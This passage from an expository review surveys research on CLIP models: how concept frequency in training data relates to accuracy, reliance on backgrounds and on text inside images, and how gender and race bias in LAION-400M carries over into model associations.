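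The two teams found relations of different strength between frequency and accuracy partly because they measured them differently. Udandarao and colleagues averaged the accuracy of all concepts with similar frequencies before fitting a line, which hides the variation among those concepts. Wen and colleagues treated each class as a separate point. For CLIP trained on YFCC-15M, their correlation of 0.41 means that frequency explains only about 17% of the variation in the classes' accuracy ranks. Frequency is therefore a good guide to the average accuracy of a large group of concepts, but not to the accuracy of any one concept.

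Wen and colleagues found fewer than ten matching captions in YFCC-15M for 29 ImageNet classes. CLIP still classified at least half the images correctly in 12 of those classes. It scored 72% on potter's wheels, which had one matching caption, and 48% on the kuvasz, which had none. The researchers acknowledge that their search may have missed some captions.

The measured effect of frequency also depends on which concepts are tested. Wen and colleagues mainly used ImageNet's classes, while Udandarao and colleagues included datasets of birds, flowers, aircraft and satellite images. When Wen and colleagues tested more datasets, frequency affected large CLIP models more on birds, flowers and satellite images than on most other datasets.

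### Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

A picture can also be unusual because of the combination of things in it. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected images and captions from two retrieval datasets whose objects each occur in the training data but never all together. They summarised the objects' separate frequencies by the geometric mean:

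$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n\right)^{1/n}$$

$f_{\text{avg}}$ is the geometric mean of the number of training examples for each object in a combination, so one rare object lowers it a great deal. If one object has a million examples and another has 100, $f_{\text{avg}}$ is 10,000, whereas the ordinary average would be about 500,000. CLIP's chance of placing a correct match among its top ten results rose consistently with $f_{\text{avg}}$. In text-to-image search, CLIP did almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns about objects independently and can recombine them.

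Some of those combinations may not have been new, because the team used the same imperfect search for concepts as Udandarao and colleagues. In a scene with three objects, any two may also have appeared together in training.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pairing matters even after allowing for each object's frequency. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

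$$\operatorname{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

If "dog" appears in 1% of captions and "leash" in 0.1%, they would appear together in 0.001% of captions by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.02%, 20 times as often, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 20, or about 3.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet class with another object, and tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than for the 5% with the lowest. Among models trained on the same data, the gap was only slightly smaller for the largest model (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

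Unusual pairs may be harder for an image generator to draw, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points. Fine-tuning on these edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs but made little difference on the generated images.

These results weaken the claim that CLIP understands objects independently, but they do not contradict the measurements of Wiedemer and colleagues, who counted a match anywhere in the top ten as correct and did not test whether PMI would improve their predictions. Accuracy on a combination seems to depend both on how often its parts appear and on how often they appear together.

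### What happens when the data change

A correlation across concepts cannot show what would happen if a dataset had more examples of one concept. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a causal test by changing how often rare content appears. The researchers grouped training images into up to 50,000 clusters by visual similarity and sampled from each cluster in proportion to $c_i^{\alpha}$, where $c_i$ is the cluster's size. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary random sampling, and $\alpha = 0$ draws equally from every cluster. At their preferred value of $\alpha = 0.2$, a cluster 1,000 times as large as another supplies only about four times as many images.

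On a filtered version of DataComp, this raised accuracy on Let It Wag! from 36.2% to 46.5% with the same number of training images processed. ImageNet accuracy rose by 3 points. In shorter runs, Let It Wag! accuracy was 13.4% with random sampling and 5.1% with $\alpha = 2$, which makes large clusters even more dominant.

These experiments show that the balance of the training data affects accuracy on rare concepts. They do not establish that the log-linear relation is causal, because a cluster can contain several concepts and Liang and colleagues did not measure the gain from adding examples of a particular one. Reducing repetition in large clusters may also have helped. When the Freiburg team added images of particular classes in a missing style, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of images added, rather than to the logarithm of that number.

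Another test is to enlarge the whole dataset. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs. The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest, so each tenfold increase gave a typical concept about ten times as many different examples. The table shows the accuracy of their largest model in per cent.

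| Task | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Landmarks, zero-shot | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Household items worldwide, zero-shot | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Where the household photographs come from, 10 labelled examples per place | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |

The two tenfold increases in the number of different examples brought nearly equal gains on both household tasks, as they would under a log-linear relation. But on ImageNet the gain fell from 4.0 points to 0.7, and on landmarks from 8.0 to 1.3. The relation might still hold for the number of times a model trained on each concept, which hardly changed because every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, with repetition for the smaller datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains on culturally diverse tasks partly to better coverage of rare concepts, but they did not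 count concepts or estimate the slope for each dataset.

The evidence on new captions is mixed, and it consists of overall scores, which cannot show whether the slope changed. In results listed by Liang and colleagues, LaCLIP, which was trained on LAION-400M with rewritten captions, scores 48.4% on Let It Wag!, compared with 39.1% for a model of the same size trained on the original captions. Its lead on ImageNet is only 2.3 points. But HQ-CLIP, which was trained on DataComp images with machine-generated captions, scores 38.2% on Let It Wag!, below the 42.4% of a model that Liang and colleagues trained on the original captions with less computation. One possible reason is that a rewritten caption can keep the name of a rare species, while a caption generated from the image may contain only a general word such as "bird".

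## Reliance on backgrounds and on text inside images

Qu and Xie found that CLIP recognises an object more easily when it appears beside things often mentioned with it in captions. Backgrounds can have the same effect. If most polar bears in the training data stand on snow, the model may fail to recognise one on grass. A model can also rely on printed words, for example by matching a book cover to its caption just by reading the title.

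### Birds on land and water

Waterbirds is a test set of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The model classifies each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives these percentage accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Landbirds | 90.5 | 99.1 |

A land background makes CLIP more likely to answer "landbird", whichever bird is in the picture. It gives that answer for 11.7% of waterbirds on water and 29.9% of waterbirds on land. The average accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background is 87.0%, which hides this gap, so researchers usually report the accuracy of the worst group, here 70.1% for waterbirds on land.

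### Animals in common and uncommon settings

Waterbirds uses artificial composites. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test set called CounterAnimal to measure the effect in real photographs. For each of many ImageNet animals, they downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs from iNaturalist, discarded unclear ones, and labelled each background by hand with one of 14 terms, such as "snow", "grass" or "sky". They then ran a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder, trained on LAION-400M, on them. If its accuracy on an animal differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds, they put the photographs with the best background in an "easy" group and those with the worst in a "hard" group. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognises 97.6% of polar bears on snow but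 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

The split is therefore based on CLIP's accuracy, not on how common each background is. To check whether the two are related, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B for each animal and counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest images. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list, although some of the counts are tiny.

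They argue that ImageNet-based tests hide this weakness because researchers designed them around the failures of ImageNet models. Web datasets have their own misleading patterns, which these tests may miss. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
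| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's private data | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
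| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the gap shrinks from 24.2 points with the smallest encoder to 10.6 with the largest. Training a ViT-B/16 model on five times as much LAION data changes its gap little, but models trained on the filtered datasets DFN-2B and DataComp have smaller gaps. The first row exaggerates the problem because Wang and colleagues used that model to choose the photographs. That model's gap fell to 23.5 points when they averaged OpenAI's 80 prompt templates instead of using the single prompt from the selection step.

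ImageNet models have smaller gaps between easy and hard photographs than most CLIP models, partly because they are more accurate to begin with. The difference is smaller when the models are equally accurate on the easy photographs. For example, the ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet and on DFN-2B both score 85.0% on the easy photographs, and the ImageNet model leads by 4.4 points on the hard ones.

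Even this lead depends on how the photographs were chosen. Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with an ImageNet ResNet-50 in place of CLIP, and the order reversed. On the new set, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model falls from 81.7% to 67.6%, while an ImageNet ResNet-101 falls from 82.4% to 59.5%. Each type of model does worse on photographs selected against its own type, which supports their argument about ImageNet-based tests. CounterAnimal therefore cannot show that CLIP generally relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do.

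### Does contrastive training help?

Wang and colleagues also prove that contrastive training can leave simplified linear encoders dependent on backgrounds. Xue and colleagues had used a similar model to argue that such training helps, and in their example the animal and the background give equally strong signals. If the background's signal is instead twice as strong as the animal's, Wang and colleagues' theorem implies an error rate of at least 69% on images with misleading backgrounds.

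The two theorems are compatible because Xue and colleagues compare contrastive training with training on labels, while the newer theorem concerns the errors that remain after contrastive training. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that the contrastive loss offers no extra robustness. They fine-tuned CLIP on images in which each of nine kinds of object usually had its own background colour, and the contrastive loss did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. But the captions named only the object, or the object and the colour, and left out the differences within a class that Xue and colleagues' argument depends on.

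### How much of the gap comes from the background

If backgrounds cause the whole gap on CounterAnimal, removing them should close it. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* They used a segmentation network to divide each image into regions, greyed out everything except one region, cropped the image to that region and classified the result with CLIP.

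They chose the region in two ways. One used the agreement and confidence of several CLIP models. The other picked the region with the highest probability for the correct class, which requires knowing the answer and so gives an upper limit on what the method could achieve.

| Test | Whole image | Region chosen without the answer | Region chosen with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy (%) | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
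| UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy (%) | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| CounterAnimal, easy–hard gap (points) | 15.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

Isolating the right object removes most or all of the worst group's errors on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, which both consist of composite images. On CounterAnimal, more than half the accuracy gap between easy and hard photographs remains, and the method of choosing the region makes little difference. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the hard photographs is about 8 to 10 points lower for reasons other than their backgrounds.

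The exact split is uncertain because cropping also enlarges the animal, which may account for some of the improvement, and a poor outline can leave some background in the picture. The researchers also tried AlphaCLIP, a modified CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input, and its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This small drop is weaker evidence against the role of backgrounds, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole image.

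*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) attributes even less of the gap to backgrounds. Its method groups similar patches of an image, blocks the encoder's attention to one group at a time, and measures how far the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. An error counts as background-driven if the patches that matter most lie mainly outside the object. A ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors, respectively, were background-driven. Multiplying these figures gives about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so background-driven errors account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap.

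This is probably an underestimate. The method would not count an error as background-driven if the animal itself had more influence on the score, but the background can still tip a close decision between two similar animals. Still, Agarwal and colleagues found that confusion between similar classes, such as jaguar and cheetah, accounted for 60% of the errors on CounterAnimal. They also point out that an animal's pose can change with its setting. For example, the easy photographs of flamingos show them in water, and the hard ones show them against the sky.

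### The same object on twenty backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark called COVAR that varies the background while keeping the object the same. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. A ViT-B/16 model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original images. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The background drove 15.6% of errors, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal.

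The 23.8 points include any damage that the editing model did to the objects, so they don't measure reliance on backgrounds alone. They still suggest that unusual settings matter more than the small corrected gap on CounterAnimal implies, perhaps because COVAR's settings are stranger (a locomotive in a living room, compared with a polar bear on grass).

Agarwal and colleagues then changed the size, position and angle of the objects and tested 18 CLIP-style models. Changing the objects' size most reduced the models' use of the right evidence. For a ViT-L/14 model trained on DataComp, it lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 32.6% and raised the share of errors driven by the background from 15.7% to 30.2%. A new viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much, to 30.3%, but left that share almost unchanged at 17.1%.

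Larger models were more accurate on COVAR, but the share of their errors driven by the background was no lower. For models trained on LAION-2B, that share was 16.9% with ViT-L/14 and 17.8% with the much larger ViT-bigG. Agarwal and colleagues recommend curated training data instead, but their results support this only weakly. With ViT-L/14, the share was 15.7% for DataComp and 17.1% for OpenAI's data, but with ViT-B/32 it was 23.6% for DataComp and 14.0% for OpenAI's data.

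### Words written on objects

CLIP can also classify an object as whatever is written on a label stuck to it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts that Goh and others showed this in 2021 with handwritten labels. Researchers call this a typographic attack, and it requires only pen and paper and no knowledge of the model. On SCAM, a later benchmark built from real photographs of such labels, accuracy dropped by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models. Words added by computer had much the same effect as handwritten ones.

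CLIP's image encoder can in effect read text in images. *Dyslexify* (2025) printed a wrong class name at a random place on ImageNet photographs and trained a linear classifier to identify the word from the encoder's internal vector. At the final layer, the classifier was more than 99% accurate for every model tested, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. Other work has traced this behaviour to particular attention heads in the later layers, which pass information about the text into the vector that CLIP compares with the class names. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) summarises work by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau which found that reading and object recognition are at least partly separable.

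### Captions that repeat the text in an image

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of CLIP's reliance on text inside images in its training data. They ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B and compared the words it found with the captions.

- About 1.08 billion images, or 55%, contained text.
- About 664 million, or 33%, contained at least one word that also appeared in the caption. Lin and colleagues call such captions "parrot captions".
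- On average, 15% of a caption's words appeared in the image, or 30% if near-matches count, which allows for misread letters.

The second figure may overstate the problem, because the matching procedure does not exclude common words such as "the". Even so, CLIP could match many of these pairs using only the text in the images.

LAION's CLIP filter probably made such pairs more common, because CLIP gives high scores to images that contain the words of their captions. When Lin and colleagues painted over the text in images, the average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas of similar shape elsewhere in the images lowered it only to 0.326. In CC12M, which was assembled without a CLIP filter, only 6% of caption words appeared in the images.

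The filter is not the only cause, because ordinary web data also seem to be enough for CLIP to learn to read. Lin and colleagues measured how strongly different models match a word to a plain image of that word. The average similarity was 0.317 for OpenAI's model, 0.368 for a model trained on LAION-2B, and 0.338 for a model trained on 1.28 billion pairs with no filtering.

### Retraining with and without text

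Lin and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on equal-sized subsets of LAION-2B. The table shows zero-shot ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 encoder trained on 3 million pairs.

| Training pairs | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4 |
| No text in the image | 22.8 |
| Text in every image | 7.1 |
| Text in every image, but no words shared with the caption | 19.3 |
| Every word of the caption appears in the image | 1.2 |

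The training images in the fourth row all contain text, yet the model does almost as well as one trained on a random sample. The damage therefore comes mainly from captions that repeat the text, rather than from the text itself. With 12 million pairs, removing images with text raised accuracy from 36.0% to 40.9%.

Pre-training on images without text lowers accuracy on tasks that require reading. Lin and colleagues tested this with BLIP, a related model that can also answer questions about images. On questions about text in a picture, accuracy was 15.4% after pre-training on a random sample of images, 13.7% on images without text and 19.1% on images that all contained text. The order was reversed on general questions about photographs, with 71.2% for the model trained without text and 68.9% for the one trained only on images with text.

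They also trained a larger CLIP model on 107 million pairs with no detected text. Its average similarity between a word and an image of that word was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's model. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's, but it had about a quarter as much training data, so it is unclear how much removing text lowered accuracy. A low similarity on plain images of words also doesn't prove that the model will no longer misclassify an object because of a label on it. *Less is More* (2023) tested this more directly by adding the name of the most easily confused class to each ImageNet test image. It concludes that removing text regions from the training data makes CLIP more robust.

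### Ambiguous class names

Some failures begin with the text encoder. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in CLIP's image vectors. For each ImageNet class, they looked for images of other things that CLIP matched strongly to the class name, then for features that contributed far more to these matches than to matches with true members of the class. They inspected these features by hand and sorted the failures into four types.

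| Type of failure | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Compound nouns | "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words with several meanings | "crane", the bird or the machine | 76 |
| Misleading visual cues | A background typical of the class | 57 |
| Text in the image | A printed word | 21 |

Dreyer and colleagues then measured how well CLIP ranks true images of a class above misleading ones, and compared CLIP with linear classifiers trained on the same image vectors. CLIP did better than the linear classifiers on misleading visual cues, but much worse on ambiguous names and text. By this comparison, ambiguity and text are the worse problems for zero-shot CLIP. However, the researchers found fewer cases involving text than visual cues, so the counts do not show that text causes more failures.

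The comparison also favours each method in a different way. A linear classifier learns from labelled pictures and doesn't use the word "crane", so the word's two meanings cannot cause errors. But 50 of the visual cues in the test came from earlier research on misleading features in ImageNet, which are the features a classifier trained on ImageNet is most likely to learn. Wang and colleagues identified the same problem in ImageNet-based tests.

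Better prompts help with some of these failures. Dreyer and colleagues measured the probability that a true image scores higher than a misleading one. Using ImageNet's full class names, which include synonyms, with prompt templates raised this probability by 15 percentage points for ambiguous words, 12 for text in images and 6 for compound nouns, but made no difference for misleading visual cues. A longer prompt can clarify which meaning of "crane" the user intends, but it does not change what the image encoder has learned about backgrounds.

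Linear classifiers on CLIP vectors can fail in ways that matter outside benchmarks. Dreyer and colleagues trained one to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, using a CLIP model adapted to skin images. The classifier learned to treat a reddish tint as evidence against melanoma. When they made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. They then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the vectors along the direction that represents redness, which reduced the drop in accuracy from about 21 points to 5.

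### Multimodal language models built on CLIP

Many multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, use a CLIP-style image encoder connected to a language model. Wang and colleagues tested two such models from 2023, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal. To save computation, they gave the models only 20 possible answers for each animal.

| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
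|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.0 | 39.7 | 8.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.1 | 30.1 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 14.3 |

The language models have smaller gaps but start from much lower accuracy. LLaVA-1.5 loses a quarter of its accuracy on the hard photographs and CLIP loses about a sixth, so LLaVA's language model does not seem to correct the weakness. As with CLIP, these gaps also include the effect of anything besides the background that makes the hard photographs harder.

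Printed words mislead LLaVA too. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) shows that the model focuses on the added word when the question is simple, but a more detailed question shifts its focus back to the object. More detailed prompts also work for CLIP in zero-shot classification. If someone writes "tape player" on a picture of a stingray, CLIP can usually still identify the stingray when both candidate captions mention the writing, as in "an image of a stingray with the word 'tape player' written on it". The encoder has kept information about the animal as well as the word, and the fuller prompt lets the model use it. But the user must know the misleading word to write such a prompt.

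## From the people shown in LAION-400M to gender bias in models

CLIP learns from web captions to link waterbirds with water, and the same captions also link people of a particular gender or race with particular words. This can produce social bias, a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes images of people depending on their perceived gender, race or other group. OpenAI researchers tested CLIP for social bias the year it was released, but its training data is private, so nobody outside the company could trace the findings to the data. LAION-400M is public, so researchers have been able to label the people in its images and compare the labels with what models learned.

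### Face images and a list of 21 classes

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, ran a ViT-L/14 model on 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by perceived race, gender and age. The model had to assign each face to one of 21 classes. Fourteen combined one of seven races with a gender, and the researchers added three crime-related classes ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). The table shows the percentage of faces the model assigned to the added classes.

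| Perceived race | Crime-related class | Non-human class |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Black faces received a non-human label almost twice as often as faces of any other group. Men received a crime-related label more often than women (16.5% versus 9.8%).

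Agarwal and colleagues do not explain why White faces received crime-related labels most often. It may be because labels naming a race fit White faces poorly. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP tends to match White people better with "a photo of a person" than with a description of their group. The labels Agarwal and colleagues used did not include "person" on its own, so "suspicious person" may have been the closest match for some of these faces.

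A second test showed how much the results depend on the list of classes. CLIP gave people under 20 crime-related labels about 18% of the time and non-human labels 14% of the time, more often than other age groups. When the researchers added the class "child" without changing the encoders, the share of people aged 10 to 19 who received either kind of label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share for people in their thirties hardly changed (13.9% to 13.4%). CLIP always picks the best match on the list, so it mislabels a child's face if no class suits it. The error rates therefore describe CLIP with one particular list of classes, and another list could change how the groups rank.

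Bias can also appear in scores that a user never sees. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress, with 300 occupations as labels, and recorded every label whose probability passed a threshold. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

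They repeated the test with labels that three commercial image-recognition services had produced for the same photographs. CLIP attached words for hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only occupations it attached more often to women were "judge" and three names for television news presenters.

High accuracy on a face benchmark does not rule out such associations. Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors for FairFace images, and on most tests the classifier identified race, gender and age more accurately than FairFace's own model.

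### Finding and labelling the people

The captions are the simplest place to look for the source of such associations. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, searched LAION-400M for captions that contain both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. A female pronoun appeared in 69.0% of the 18,742 such captions with "nurse" and 25.8% of the 11,939 with "CEO". But most captions contain no pronoun, and the ones that do may not be typical.

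Girrbach and colleagues labelled the images instead. They had downloaded LAION-400M in September 2022, when 90.7% of its images were still online, which gave them about 376 million. They labelled these in four main steps.

1. A detection network called YOLO11 drew a box around each person it found. The researchers set a low confidence threshold so that it would miss few people, and it returned about 277 million boxes.
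2. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
3. Three multimodal language models labelled the people in 3 million boxes as "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers chose 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all with the same label from all three models, and used most of them to fine-tune a SigLIP model, which then labelled every box.
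4. They trained a second SigLIP classifier for seven categories of race or ethnicity. To find examples, they searched the captions for names of countries and groups, and kept a box only if all three language models agreed with the category that the caption suggested.

One person checked the boxes on 200 images. Of these, 82.5% had no errors, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box.

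The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out boxes from its own dataset. This figure overstates its accuracy, because the three language models had agreed on only about 73% of the 3 million boxes, and the held-out set contains almost none of the boxes on which they disagreed. On two independent datasets with human labels, accuracy was 95% and 90%, and Girrbach and colleagues attribute much of the lower figure to errors in that dataset's labels.

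Race and ethnicity were harder. Two people labelled 648 images, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which two sets of labels agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier. If the seven categories and "unclear" were equally common, a kappa of 0.654 would mean that the two people agreed on about 70% of the images. The classifier is thus almost as consistent with people as they are with each other, but the categories themselves are uncertain. All the labels describe how a person looks to others, which may differ from how that person identifies, and the gender labels leave out non-binary people.

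### Who appears, and beside which words

Of the 200 million boxes, 42% show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. White people are heavily over-represented, probably by more than the labels indicate, because the classifier is more likely to mark a White person as "unclear" than someone from another group. About 600,000 images with a person in them have captions that name the United States, and about the same number have captions that name India. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia are named less often than their populations would suggest.

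CC12M, the smaller web dataset built without a CLIP filter, has a similar make-up, so LAION's filter is probably not the main reason for these imbalances.

Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "arrest". Men appeared beside these words 57% more often than expected, Black people 51% more often, and Middle Eastern people 206% more often. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of captions for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people, the highest share of any racial or ethnic group.

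A crime word in a caption doesn't mean that the person in the picture is a criminal. A caption with "arrest" or "prosecution" may accompany a photograph of a police officer or a lawyer, and the list of crime words includes "battery", which on a shopping page usually means a power source. For Middle Eastern people, the classifier's labels may also raise the figure. The researchers found its training examples partly through country names such as Iraq and Syria, and many web photographs from those countries show armed conflict. A classifier that had learned to use military settings as a cue would label more people in such photographs as Middle Eastern. Girrbach and colleagues do not report testing for this.

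These associations also differ from those in the 2021 audit, in which White and Indian faces received the most crime-related labels. OpenAI's model was trained on different data and could only assign labels from a fixed list, so the two results are not directly comparable.

To look beyond words chosen in advance, Girrbach and colleagues had a language model describe each person and used sparse autoencoders to find recurring topics in the descriptions. Topics strongly associated with Middle Eastern men included Islam, weapons and the military, and those associated with Black men included basketball, football and assault. Topics associated with White people included health, ageing, pregnancy and flowers. The researchers interpret such general topics as a sign that the dataset treats White people as the default.

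### Following "nurse" from the captions to the model

To test whether models pick up these imbalances, Girrbach and colleagues compared data and models word by word. They used 2,261 names of social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", each of which occurs at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each word $c$, they took the captions that contain it and kept those whose images show only women or only men. The measure of dataset bias is the female share

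$$r_c = \frac{n_F}{n_F + n_M}$$

where $n_F$ and $n_M$ are the numbers of images with only women and only men.

The measure of model bias compares the word's text vector with the vectors of a fixed set of probe images, some of women and some of men. Let $m_F$ and $m_M$ be the word's average cosine similarity with the images of women and of men, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of its similarity over all the probe images. The association score is

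$$d_c = \frac{m_F - m_M}{\sigma}$$

A positive score means CLIP associates the word more with women. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all words on the same scale, since some words have more widely spread similarities than others.

This example for "nurse" uses the 69.0% from Hamidieh and colleagues' pronoun count as a proxy for its female share, and all its other values are invented. If the average similarity of "nurse" is 0.24 with the images of women and 0.22 with those of men, and the standard deviation is 0.025, the association score is 0.02/0.025, or 0.8. Real scores can be about this large. Using a nearly identical formula, Hamidieh and colleagues found that the occupation most associated with women in a model trained on LAION-2B was "princess", at 1.09, and the one most associated with men was "delivery man", at 0.95.

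The next step is to fit a straight line through all the words, with the female share on one axis and the association score on the other. If the line were $\hat d = 3(r - 0.55)$, it would predict a score of 0.42 for "nurse", which is 0.38 too low. The quality of the fit over all words is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (d_c-\hat d_c)^2}{\sum_c (d_c-\bar d)^2}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average score. If $\bar d$ were −0.2, "nurse" would lie 1.0 above the average, and its squared distance from the average would be 1.00. Its squared distance from the line is 0.38², or about 0.14. If every word had the same two distances, $R^2$ would be 0.86.

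For a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder trained on LAION-400M, $R^2$ was 0.71 when the probe images were people from LAION-400M, 0.57 with computer-generated faces, and 0.64 with ordinary web photographs. Similar trends held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was worse for a second word list, from Hamidieh and colleagues, possibly because many of its adjectives also describe things other than people.

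The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses a CLIP text encoder to interpret its prompts. For each word, they generated 100 pictures with exactly one person whose perceived gender was clear, and calculated the share that showed women. $R^2$ was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for another. These models had trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the comparison assumes that those parts resemble LAION-400M.

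### What the fit leaves open

Girrbach and colleagues write that a linear fit predicts 60 to 70% of the gender bias in these models. This figure is $R^2$, the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for, not the share of the bias that the data cause. $R^2$ would be the same if training had doubled every word's association score, which would make the fitted line twice as steep, or shifted every score towards men by the same amount. A high $R^2$ shows that words with a higher female share in the data tend to have a higher score in the model, but not how large the bias is or whether the model exaggerates it.

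The fit is correlational, so other properties of the data could explain part of it. Captions that mention nurses may also contain "she" or describe particular clothes, and CLIP may learn to associate nurses with women through those details. Testing the effect of the female share itself requires changing that share and retraining the model, as experiments with rebalanced data do.

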